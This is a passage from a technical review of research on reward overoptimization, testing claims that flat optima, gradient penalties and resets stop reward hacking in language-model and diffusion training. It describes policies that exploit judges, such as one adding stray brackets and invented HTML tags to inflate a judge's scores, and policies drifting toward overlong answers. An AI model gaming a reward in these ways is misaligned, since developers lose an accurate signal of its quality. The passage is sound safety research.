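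Suppose the action has one component, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, β = 10, h = 0.05 and D = 0.1. The three terms of G are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so G = 1.8. For K = 3 and δ = 0.5, r is 0.42, or 4.2 standard deviations, and at most about one pair in 19,000 can be sharp. But if the action has 1,000 components, each with the same noise, m rises from 0.08 to about 3.2 and G rises to more than 30. Because G is now larger than K/δ, which is 6, the proposition gives no limit on the share of sharp pairs.

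Flatness also contributes less to this result than it seems to. If the weights are at an exact maximum for a prompt and can move the mean action in every direction, the expected reward must have zero slope in every direction, whether the maximum is flat or sharp. Otherwise, some weight change would raise it. The first two terms of G are then unnecessary, leaving βm, which is 0.8 in the example with one component. These flatness terms matter if training stops before the maximum, or if the weights are at a maximum only for the average over prompts.

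The argument therefore depends mostly on the smoothness assumption. Suppose a proxy's score oscillates between 2 points above and 2 points below its average, with peaks about 0.13 apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 averages out the oscillations almost completely, so the expected reward is nearly flat, varying by less than 0.0001 as the mean action moves. Yet about 17% of output pairs have scores that differ by more than 3 points.

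This doesn't contradict the proposition, because β would have to be 5,000 for such a proxy, which would make the limit useless. But β must also be very large for a judge whose score jumps when an answer contains stray brackets, so the proposition is weakest for the kind of exploit that motivated it. Flatness might matter more in a version that used the proxy's curvature near the optimum instead of a single β for all outputs.

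### What a sharp pair costs

The last step of the proof is the most solid. It assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz, meaning that the true rewards of two outputs differ by at most L times the distance between the outputs. Two outputs within δ of each other therefore differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If their proxy scores differ by more than K, and K is larger than Lδ, the proxy must be overconfident about which one people prefer.

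The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a difference between probabilities. The true chance that people prefer the output with the higher proxy score is at most σ(Lδ), but the proxy puts it above σ(K). The extra loss on a pair, compared with a perfect reward model, is the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities. A standard inequality puts this at no less than twice the squared difference between them. Averaging over all pairs gives

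extra Bradley–Terry loss ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P,

where P is the probability that two of the policy's outputs form a sharp pair.

For K = 3 and Lδ = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.953 and 0.622. Twice the squared difference is 0.218, so if 5% of pairs are sharp, the extra loss is at least 0.011. Calculating the KL divergence directly raises this minimum to 0.026. Both numbers are small compared with 0.69, the loss from random guessing, but they are minimums and include only the errors on sharp pairs.

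This step holds for any kind of output with a distance for which the true reward is Lipschitz. It doesn't require continuous outputs or normally distributed noise.

### A proxy that rises gently

Together, the links do not prove that flatness makes the proxy accurate. The first three, if they hold, make sharp pairs rare, and the last shows that sharp pairs add to the loss. But removing one source of error does not limit the error that remains. If P is zero, the formula implies only that the extra loss is at least zero, which is true of every reward model.

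The argument can fail when a reward model prefers long answers. Suppose the true reward rises by 0.5 points per 100 words, peaks at 1 for 200-word answers, and then falls at the same rate. The proxy rises by the same 0.5 points per 100 words until it reaches 5 at 1,000 words, then stays flat. Training moves the policy's average answer length from about 200 words to about 1,200, with a standard deviation of 50 words before and after.

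| | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 200 words | 1,200 words |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 5 |
| True reward | 0.8 | −4 |
| Sharp pairs (K = 3, δ = 100 words) | none | none |
| Extra Bradley–Terry loss | 0.021 | 0.015 |

Neither reward changes by more than 0.5 points over 100 words, so there are no sharp pairs at any stage. The trained policy sits on a plateau, where the gradient is almost zero. A gradient penalty would therefore have little effect on it, and someone watching the gradient norm would see nothing wrong.

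Even the ideal objective, which uses the Bradley–Terry loss itself as the penalty, would score the trained policy above the starting one. The trained policy has a higher proxy reward and a lower extra loss, although its true reward has fallen by almost 5 points. Its extra loss is lower because the loss is computed only on pairs of the policy's current outputs, which are all about equally bad. On a pair with a 1,200-word answer and a 200-word one, the proxy scores the long answer 4 points higher when the short one is really 5 points better, and the extra loss is about 3.95. A low loss on current outputs therefore doesn't show that they are better than the starting ones. To check that, we have to compare old outputs with new ones.

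Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out "convergence to flat but incorrect regions" of the proxy, in which case a gradient penalty could even cause reward hacking. They report that they did not observe this and know of no proxy rewards with flat, incorrect maxima. A preference for length is a plausible candidate. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describe how standard reward models learn to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. We don't know whether the scores of real reward models level off as in the example, but a learned bias need not be a narrow peak. The conference listing of Ackermann and colleagues' paper is titled *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but another version replaces "Prevents" with "Mitigates", which fits the proof better.

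A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Replacing RL w Parameter Based Evolutionary Strategies* makes a broader objection. Whether a strategy counts as reward hacking depends on what people wanted, and neither the policy nor the reward function contains that information. The commenter therefore doubts that hacked solutions are generally more sensitive to weight changes than intended ones. The discussion also suggests testing this directly by measuring the reward around hacked solutions and comparing it with the reward around other solutions.

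### Applying the argument to text

A language model chooses from a discrete set of outputs, so it has no mean action to shift and no normally distributed noise. The step from weights to actions and the limit on sharp pairs both depend on these. Ackermann and colleagues state that their theory doesn't cover language models directly, and they rely on experiments to connect the two.

Lee and Yoon tested two simple games with discrete actions, CartPole and LunarLander, by adding noise to the scores that the network assigns to each action. In CartPole, the average reward fell from 500 to 464 with PPO and to 481 with SAM. In LunarLander, it fell from 200 to 175 with PPO and to 188 with SAM. But this noise only changes how likely each action is, much as a small weight change would, so it doesn't test what happens when an output is replaced by a similar one.

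The last step of the proof can apply to text if we can define a suitable distance between answers. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using the internal representation of the model being trained, but this changes during training, so the distance between two answers could change even though their text stays the same. Using a frozen copy of the model would avoid this.

No distance makes the true reward smooth for every task. In a maths problem, changing one digit of the final answer can make a correct solution wrong. If this lowers the true reward by 4 points, Lδ must be at least 4 for any δ large enough to include both solutions. A proxy that scores them 4 points apart is then accurate, even though it is very sharp. Ackermann and colleagues concede that one could see the true reward in reasoning tasks as nonzero only for a unique answer in a specific format.

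For formatting exploits, the distance is easier to justify, but a policy can reduce the number of sharp pairs by producing less varied answers. For example, one judge gives a wrong answer 1 point and the same answer with stray brackets 5 points. Both answers have the same meaning and true reward, so every mixed pair, with one answer of each kind, is sharp and has an extra Bradley–Terry loss of 1.32. When the policy chooses each answer half the time, half of all pairs are mixed, and the average extra loss is 0.66. When it chooses the bracketed answer 99.3% of the time, only 1.4% of pairs are mixed, and the average extra loss falls to 0.018. The judge is no more accurate than before, and the loss falls only because the policy rarely produces the comparison that reveals the mistake.

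### Rescaling the weights

The argument's premise concerns a ball of weight changes measured in Euclidean distance, so Dinh and colleagues' objection applies to it. Rescaling a network can change E by any factor without affecting its outputs, so it can't change the conclusion, which is only about outputs. If the smallest singular value replaces ‖J‖, the implication holds for every way of writing down the weights, but the strength of the guarantee varies.

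For example, an action might have two components, a₁b₁ and a₂b₂, with the best action at (1, 1) and a reward that falls by half the squared distance from it. If all four weights are 1 and we allow a reward drop of h = 0.005, E is about 0.07, both singular values are 1.41, and the guaranteed radius is 0.1, which is exactly how far the action can move before the reward drops that much. Multiplying a₁ by 10 and dividing b₁ by 10 leaves the policy unchanged but shrinks E to about 0.01. The singular values become 10 and 1.41, so the guaranteed radius falls to 0.014.

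We therefore can't conclude from a smaller E that a policy has more sharp pairs or a less accurate proxy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that SAM is sensitive to rescaling and mention the adaptive version as a remedy, but their definition of sharpness also uses straight-line distance.

Gradient regularization has the same weakness, because training can lower the penalty by balancing the sizes of the weights without changing any output. The survey of implicit bias cites a related result for linear networks, where a bias toward flat minima leads to layers of balanced size. Part of the flatness gained from a penalty could come from this balancing, which would not change the proxy's accuracy.

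If we measured the ball in KL divergence, rescaling the weights would have no effect. For a policy whose action noise has the same standard deviation s in every component, a KL limit of κ allows any shift of the mean action up to a length of s√(2κ), so the Jacobian isn't needed. The policy that writes 1,200-word answers would still pass as flat, because the proxy barely changes on the plateau however we measure distance.

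## Experiments with language models

The proof that links flat optima to accurate rewards covers only policies with continuous actions, so Ackermann and colleagues rely on experiments for language models. They first checked whether the gradient norm, the policy's sharpness and the proxy's accuracy change together during training. The policy, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, summarized Reddit posts. They trained the proxy on about 278,000 pairs of summaries labelled by the gold reward model, Skywork-Reward, which has 8 billion parameters.

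They estimated sharpness from 32 random changes to the policy's weights. To measure the proxy's accuracy, they sampled pairs of summaries from the current policy, used the gold model to label the better summary in each pair, and calculated the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on those labels.

They trained this policy with reference resets. About every 200 steps, the current policy became the new reference point for the KL penalty, so the policy could move further. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the Bradley–Terry loss all fell.

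A rise and fall that repeats with every reset is better evidence than a shared drift over one run, but each reset disturbs all three quantities at once. After a reset, the policy learns quickly, which makes the gradient large, and it begins to write summaries that the proxy may rank less accurately. Both effects fade as the policy settles, so the three curves could move together even if sharpness had no influence on accuracy. The loss can also fall just because a settled policy produces fewer of the comparisons that reveal the proxy's mistakes.

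Neither the gradient norm nor this sharpness measure is invariant to rescaling the weights. That is a minor problem within this run, which has one network, one reward model and a very low learning rate, so the scale of the weights can't have changed much. It would be a serious problem when comparing, say, a Pythia model with a Qwen model.

### A policy that exploits its judge

The other correlational result comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, wrote solutions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that was given the correct answers rated them from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the judge's scores climbed steeply, while the policy's accuracy on test problems peaked early and then collapsed. The policy had learned to add superfluous brackets and made-up HTML tags, which distorted the judge's ratings. The gradient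 norm rose as the policy began doing this.

A rise that coincides with the exploit gives a developer little advance warning. The gradient norm can also spike when nothing is wrong. In the summarization run, it spiked after every reset, yet the policies trained with resets ended up writing better summaries than those trained without them. Stopping at the first spike would have ended that run at its first reset. A spike in the norm seems to indicate that the policy is changing quickly, whether or not it is improving.

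### Resets against a fixed KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues then tested whether resets improve the final policy. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summary to the human-written one.

| Policy | Imitation only | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO with a fixed KL penalty | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
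| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resets raised the win rate by about 16 points for the smaller model in each family. They added 8 points for the larger Pythia model and nothing for the larger Qwen model. Two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend, and a policy that already wins 82% of comparisons has less room to improve. But these results give no reason to expect large gains from resets in much bigger models.

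The fixed penalty was a strong baseline, at least for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, for which the researchers tried six strengths. When they plotted this model's gold score against KL divergence, the runs with resets scored higher at a given KL than the runs with any fixed penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a KL penalty changed how far the policy moved but not the gold score at a given distance. Here, two policies trained on the same proxy can differ in quality at the same distance from the start, so a predictor other than KL might explain the difference. Sharpness measurements for those policies at matched KL are missing, and they would show whether the better policies are also flatter.

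Resets made little difference to DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose scores could have sharp peaks for the policy to exploit. But Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO overoptimizes its implicit reward much as other methods overoptimize a separate reward model, so DPO still has the problem that resets are supposed to reduce.

### Resets or just a weaker penalty?

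Liu and colleagues, who proposed resets for reasoning models in 2025, gave a simpler explanation of why resets help. Late in training, the KL penalty can become so large that it outweighs the reward, and a reset brings it back to zero. If this is the only reason resets help, a weaker penalty should work just as well.

The mathematics seems to support them. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is proportional to π₀ exp(r/β), where π₀ is the reference policy and r is the proxy reward. After a reset, this policy becomes the reference, and the next round multiplies it by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the result is

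π₀ exp(kr/β),

which is the best policy for a single round with a penalty of β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore lead to the same place as one long run at β = 0.06.

Ackermann and colleagues made this comparison with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. After 1,200 steps the two runs had similar proxy rewards, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. They also tried weakening the penalty in stages, to β/2, β/3 and so on, while keeping the original reference. This worked clearly better than a fixed penalty but not as well as resets.

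These are good objections to the simpler explanation. The formula describes where training would end if every round fully converged, and the experiments show that the route matters too. They don't show that flatness makes one route better than another. To explain why the staged penalty failed, the researchers say that resets keep the policy close to the good region it found in the previous round, which would help whether or not that region is flat. They also found that policies trained with resets had higher gold rewards at the same Bradley–Terry loss, so the proxy's accuracy on current outputs, which flatness is supposed to protect, can't account for the whole benefit.

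Another result fits the flatness account better. When the researchers spaced the resets further apart, with 1,500 training steps in total, the policy generally reached a higher gold reward for a given KL. The gradient norm keeps falling after the proxy reward has stalled, so longer rounds end in flatter regions. The researchers settled on 200 steps because 400 took too much computation.

### Penalizing the gradient directly

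Explicit gradient regularization should be a cleaner test because it requires neither resets nor a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues use the finite-difference method, which computes the gradient before and after a tiny change to the weights. They reuse the same responses for both gradients, so the method adds little time. In one experiment, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step, while the penalty lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds.

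One experiment tested the penalty on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and later compared the policies' answers with reference answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
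| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers stopped each run according to its win rate during training, so these figures estimate the policy's peak quality. They don't measure how far the policy had moved when it reached that peak.

The 6-point lead over the KL penalty at 3 billion parameters is the largest in the table, and also the least certain. It comes from a single pipeline, with two strengths of KL penalty and one strength of gradient penalty. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they repeated the whole pipeline three times, including the imitation training and the reward model:

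| Training | Pipeline 1 | Pipeline 2 | Pipeline 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% | 30.4% |
| Resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 30.6% |
| Gradient regularization | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |

The figures for this model in the earlier table come from the second pipeline. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all three pipelines, which would happen one time in eight if the two were equally good. Resets won in the third pipeline, which had the most accurate reward model. Ackermann and colleagues point out that there is less reward hacking to prevent when the reward model is accurate, and that gradient regularization helped most when it was weak. A defence against overoptimization should show this pattern, but three reward models are a small sample. The choice of pipeline changed the win rate by 12 to 20 points, far more than the choice of regularization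 did.

The runs with gradient regularization also reached their stopping point sooner, after 22, 9 and 17 minutes, compared with 30, 41 and 20 for the KL penalty. The researchers count this as faster convergence, which is a practical advantage. But if resistance to overoptimization means being able to train for longer before quality falls, an earlier peak isn't evidence of it. Nor do the times show which method is more resistant, because a policy can change a lot in a short time.

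The learning rates also differed, because the researchers tuned the rate for each method and chose 5 × 10⁻⁶ for gradient regularization and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the others. This makes the comparison fair, but the result harder to explain. Barrett and Dherin showed that a higher learning rate itself penalizes steep slopes, and it also changes how far the policy moves, so the explicit penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

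### Maths problems with a rule and with a judge

The most striking results are on GSM8K. The table shows accuracy on test problems after training, with either a rule or the 1.5-billion-parameter judge checking the answers. The ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds, which the researchers ran only for the smaller policy.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
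|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 72.9% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 72.4% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 75.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, training the larger policy against the judge reduced its accuracy on the problems from 37.5% to 1.9%. Gradient regularization prevented most of this overoptimization. The regularized policy still finished 8 points below the one trained with the rule, so the judge's mistakes may have done some harm.

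These figures are from the end of training, unlike the AlpacaFarm results. Accuracy peaked early in the run with the smaller policy, so a developer who stopped training near that peak would have lost less than the last column suggests.

The comparison with the KL penalty is weaker than it looks because Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty for these problems, but took conservative values from their earlier experiments. For the smaller policy with the rule, adding the KL penalty lowered accuracy by 8 points compared with no regularization, so its strength was probably wrong for this task. They also tried two learning rates with gradient regularization and with no regularization, but don't mention doing so with the KL penalty. Tuning the KL penalty might have narrowed its gap with gradient regularization.

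Gradient regularization with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge reached about the same accuracy as unregularized training with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The regularized run took 84 minutes and the unregularized run took 88, so the penalty added no more time than the larger judge did.

Ackermann and colleagues also interpret the results with the rule-based reward as reward hacking. This reward gives up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for following the required format. Policies trained without regularization earned more formatting points but gave fewer correct answers. This fits a broad definition of reward hacking, since the total score is a poor proxy for accuracy. But the developers chose the weights and could have fixed the problem by changing them.

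They find a similar pattern on MATH, a harder set of problems, where a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 57.6% with gradient regularization and 54.8% without. They sorted the problems into five groups by how well the policy did on them before training. Between steps 250 and 1,000, the unregularized policy improved on the easiest group and got worse on the other four. With gradient regularization, accuracy rose in all five groups. They conclude that the unregularized policy learned the easy problems at the expense of the hard ones. But its largest drop, from 76.2% to 73.9%, was in the second-easiest group, while the hardest fell only from 15.2% to 14.3%. A general loss of stability, or overfitting to the training problems, would explain these figures about as well.

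### What the penalty actually computes

Reusing the same responses for both gradients is an approximation, because the policy would produce each response with a slightly different probability once the weights have moved. Ackermann and colleagues tried two more accurate versions on the summarization task with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. One reweights the old responses to correct for the change in probability, and the other samples new ones. They also tried moving all the weights, whereas the standard method keeps the first and last layers fixed. The table shows win rates for four strengths of the penalty, γ, with one seed each.

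| γ | Reused responses | Reweighted responses | New responses | Reused responses, all weights moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 48.7% | 52.2% | 53.0% | 48.9% |
| 0.001 | 58.4% | 49.4% | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| 0.003 | 55.5% | 54.6% | 48.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 47.6% | 42.9% | 39.3% | 47.0% |

The shortcut had the best single result, 58.4%. The best results with reweighted and new responses were 54.6% and 53.0%. The researchers attribute the gap to new samples making the gradient estimate noisier, and they consider the correction unnecessary because the probabilities hardly change. The correction weights averaged about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Noise could reasonably explain part of the gap. The order of the methods reverses at the lowest strength, so one seed isn't enough to rank them reliably.

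But the shortcut also changes what the penalty measures. The gradient of the penalty depends on the Hessian of the expected reward, which for a policy has two parts:

H = E[A ∇² log π] + E[A s sᵀ],

where A is a response's reward minus the average, and s is the gradient of its log-probability, log π. The second part is there because a change in the weights changes how often the policy gives each response. When both gradients use the same responses without reweighting, that part drops out.

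If each output has its own logit, as in the example with outputs A, B and C, ∇² log π is the same for every output. The first part is then a constant times the average of A, which is zero, so the penalty has no effect. In a language model, which is more complicated, the first part doesn't vanish. Still, the version that works best doesn't estimate the slope of the expected reward as the theory requires. Foret and colleagues similarly found that restoring the missing terms in SAM made the results worse. In both cases, the method may be useful for reasons other than the one that inspired it.

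In the same ablation, the best win rate for explicit gradient regularization is below both the 62.2% that a tuned KL penalty reached and the 78.1% that resets reached in an experiment with the same model, task and gold reward. The paper doesn't state how long the ablation runs lasted, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and a longer run might have done better. But these are the paper's only win rates for explicit gradient regularization on this task, and they don't show an advantage over the KL penalty.

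### Comparing one run with another

A warning sign has to distinguish between runs, and one experiment comes close to testing this. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize with several strengths of gradient penalty, and measured the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on 4,096 pairs of the policy's own summaries. Stronger penalties gave lower losses. With a strong penalty, the loss fell below its starting value, which they did not see with a KL penalty or resets. Slow learning can't explain this drop, because a policy that barely moved would keep its original loss.

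The result is good evidence that the penalty steers the policy toward outputs that the proxy ranks correctly. It doesn't show whether those outputs are better than the old ones, because the loss compares current outputs only with each other. It also doesn't show that measuring sharpness would have predicted the outcome, since the runs differed in a setting that the researchers chose.

A direct test of whether sharpness predicts resistance to overoptimization would compare runs that differ only in their random seed. Ackermann and colleagues had the gold scores, KL divergences and gradient norms, but they didn't analyze how sharpness relates to where the gold score peaks.

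### Flatness and variety in reasoning

Flat-RLVR, a method Kim and colleagues published in October 2026, applies SAM to reward training for a different purpose. Models trained with rule-based rewards often become better at solving a problem on the first try but solve fewer problems than before when they get hundreds of tries. They concentrate on solutions they already find easily and lose rarer ones that also work. Researchers measure this with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct.

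Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,500 competition problems with ordinary GRPO and with Flat-RLVR, which uses a SAM update at every tenth step. They measured sharpness by adding random noise to the trained weights, in proportion to their size, and recording the average rise in the GRPO loss on a fixed batch of 32 prompts. The loss rose by 0.443 after ordinary GRPO and by 0.060 after Flat-RLVR, about a seventh as much. Scaling the noise to the weights removes the simplest effects of rescaling, which makes this a better measure than one based on equal changes to every weight. However, the result comes from one pair of models and has no error bars.

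The averages over five sets of competition problems, with 95% intervals from three seeds, were as follows.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.6 ± 1.0% | 64.8 ± 3.7% |
| GRPO with Flat-RLVR | 15.2 ± 0.6% | 67.3 ± 3.0% |

The intervals overlap in both columns. Another table in the paper gives intervals less than half as wide for the same Pass@256 averages, also labelled 95%, so it isn't clear how precise the results are. The evidence is stronger across experiments, since the average Pass@256 rose in all six combinations of two models and three training algorithms, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. It also rose by 2 points with a 3-billion-parameter model and by 4 points on programming problems, where Pass@1 fell by 2.2 points.

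Most of the gain in the table comes from small sets of problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, Pass@256 fell from 72.7% to 72.5%. On the 2026 edition of AIME, an American contest with 30 problems, it rose from 44.4% to 52.2%. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a policy that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 256 tries. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored 26.7% and 23.3% on the two most recent editions after ordinary GRPO. With scores this close to chance, a policy could improve by guessing more widely, without reasoning any better.

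SAM also needed substantial modification. In an ablation with one run per method, adding plain SAM to GRPO raised Pass@256 from 63.1% to 64.6% but cut Pass@1 from 15.2% to 9.8%. In another test, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the training reward collapsed to zero unless the researchers gradually reduced the size of SAM's uphill step. The full method also shrinks the step when the policy fails at most problems, and subtracts the mean from each gradient. These additions restored most of the lost accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much of the final result is due to flatness.

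Even if flatness explains the result, the experiment measures variety under a reward that is hard to exploit. The reward is a rule that checks the final answer, and Pass@1 applies essentially the same check to new problems, so there is hardly any gap between the proxy and the measured quality. Variety also doesn't show whether a policy is overoptimizing, since a policy can lose variety without overoptimizing and can exploit a judge in many different ways. Flat-RLVR shows that flatness-seeking training is possible for language models, but not that the resulting policies resist a flawed reward for longer.

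Kim and colleagues' method also rests on a different theory from the gradient penalty. Kim and colleagues assume that the first part of the Hessian, E[A ∇² log π], cancels out, and derive the benefit of flatness from the second part, E[A s sᵀ]. Ackermann and colleagues' method removes that second part by reusing responses. Success with one method is therefore weak evidence about why the other works.

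### Smaller gradients through token weights

*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (Le, Ngo Van et al., 2025) presents a version of GRPO that reduces the gradient norm without first moving the weights uphill. In the paper's analysis, a token's contribution to the gradient grows with 1 − p, where p is the token's probability under the policy. A token with a probability of 0.1 can therefore contribute about nine times as much as one with a probability of 0.9. The method scales down the contributions of low-probability tokens to make the contributions more even.

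Accuracy improved in most tests. Average accuracy over five sets of maths problems rose from 40.6% to 43.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with one training set, and from 41.2% to 42.3% with another. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 42% to 63%. The gradient norm also spiked less often during training.

Multiplying a loss by one half also halves its gradient, and the token weights have a similar effect on selected parts of the loss, so a smaller gradient norm is not evidence of a flatter surface here. The method's theory is a PAC-Bayes bound on the gap between training and test performance for the same reward, so it concerns overfitting. The main experiments use checkable rewards and measure accuracy, but do not compare a proxy with a better standard.

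The method of Le and colleagues may even work against the aim of Flat-RLVR. It reduces what the policy learns from low-probability tokens, which rare correct solutions tend to contain. Both papers describe their methods as controlling sharpness, but a developer who wanted to preserve unusual solutions would have reason to choose Flat-RLVR and avoid the other method.

### Flattening a preference loss

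At a flat optimum of the DPO loss, small weight changes barely affect how well the policy fits a fixed set of preferences. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses SAM to address a known problem with DPO. Training lowers the probability of rejected answers, but it often lowers the probability of preferred answers too, while answers that were already very likely under the policy become more likely. According to the paper's analysis, this shift happens fastest in the directions where the loss curves most, and SAM slows it down. The method applies SAM's uphill step only to the output layer, which adds 2% to 3% to the training time.

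In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarize, adding SAM to DPO raised the win rate against the starting policy from 84.2% to 89.6%, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. Against the human-preferred summaries, the win rate rose from 34.8% to 36.6%. In a safety test, Google's Gemma-2B refused 72.3% of harmful requests before training, 70.8% after ordinary DPO, and 75.4% after DPO with SAM. When SAM's uphill step was ten to a hundred times too large, the summaries were worse than those from ordinary DPO.

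The change in flatness was small, with the trace of the Hessian falling by 11%, from 13,370 to 11,860, in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Flat-RLVR changed its own measure of sharpness by a factor of seven but gained a few points at most. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ, but it doesn't suggest that more flatness brings more benefit.

This work is closer to overoptimization than the maths experiments, because DPO policies get worse with too much training. Luo and colleagues' main results compare finished policies, so they show that SAM improves DPO but not that it makes further training less harmful. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against KL for ordinary DPO. Repeating this with and without SAM would show whether flattening the loss moves the peak in win rate.

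In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) flatten a preference loss over only a small part of the network. They train a simple classifier to tell safe responses from unsafe ones using the network's internal activity, then rank neurons by how closely they match what the classifier has learned. Their method, ShaPO, applies SAM's uphill step to the top 1%. One version uses the DPO loss. Another uses a reward model to estimate how strongly one response should be preferred to another, but the responses still come from a fixed dataset.

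They test whether safety training holds up on unfamiliar benchmarks and when some preference labels are deliberately wrong, and report consistent improvements over standard methods. Wrong labels are one cause of a bad proxy, so these results have some bearing on reward training. But in overoptimization, the policy finds outputs that the proxy misjudges, and a policy trained on a fixed set of responses has less opportunity to find them.

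ShaPO suggests that random changes to the weights may be a poor way to measure sharpness. Yang and colleagues found that changing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, chosen with the classifier, accounted for more than 80% of the worst-case rise in the loss. Changing randomly chosen neurons accounted for much less. Only a tiny part of a random change to all the weights would fall on such a small group. If the expected reward is as unevenly sensitive to weight changes as this preference loss, the 32 random changes that Ackermann and colleagues used would miss most of the worst-case sharpness, and two policies with the same measured value could differ greatly in their worst-case sharpness.

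## Experiments with diffusion models

Many reward models for images are differentiable, so researchers can use the gradient to find the small change to the pixels that would lower the score fastest. They don't have to search for a sharp direction with random changes. Kim and Sim used the gradient to measure how sharp a reward model is around a generator's images, and then trained generators to avoid the sharp regions. To test whether this reduces overoptimization, they also needed a substitute for the true reward.

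### Judging one reward with another

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure called cross-reward generalization in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024). They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward and scored its images with a different reward model. If the second score stalls or falls while the first keeps climbing, the generator is probably exploiting the first reward. They plotted the two scores against each other instead of time, which lets us compare training methods at the same level of training reward.

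Zhang and colleagues traced overoptimization to two causes. The first is that the reward depends only on the finished picture, although the generator makes it in 50 steps. Their algorithm, TDPO, therefore trains a small extra network, the critic, to estimate a reward for every step. The second cause is primacy bias, the tendency of a network to overfit what it learned early in training. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had recommended resetting dormant neurons, which rarely activate. But when Zhang and colleagues reset the critic's dormant neurons, overoptimization got worse. Resetting its active neurons every ten passes reduced overoptimization, and worked better than a KL penalty when they trained on attractiveness and evaluated with ImageReward, a model of human preferences. They didn't measure sharpness, and their results are curves from runs with a single random seed, with all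 scores coming from reward models.

Cross-reward evaluation can be no more reliable than the second reward model. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) asked three people to judge whether each of 27,500 images matched its prompt. Given one image that matched and one that didn't, ImageReward scored the matching image higher 66% to 77% of the time, depending on the type of prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. PickScore, another preference model, did so 73% to 79% of the time.

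Human raters are a better check, but the result depends on what they judge. Kim, Jeong and colleagues also proposed a method that lowers an image's score if the image would fit a slightly different prompt almost as well. Raters found that images from a model trained on this reward with reinforcement learning matched their prompts much better but were of lower quality. The researchers suspect this happened because the people who labelled their tuning data had mainly judged how well images matched their prompts.

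### Later remedies

The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (March 2026) sorts the proposed remedies into types, including changes to PPO's clipping rule, penalties based on uncertainty, and detectors for visual artifacts. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the uncertainty methods. It applies a KL penalty only to images that beat most of the batch on the training reward but do much less well on two other reward models. These make up about 10% of each batch. It also resets the penalty's reference point from time to time, as Ackermann and colleagues did with language models, and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest.

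The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The training did not use PickScore or HPSv3, a third preference model. The other two reward models are not independent checks, because the method uses them to pick out suspicious images.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 |
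|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| GRPO | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 |
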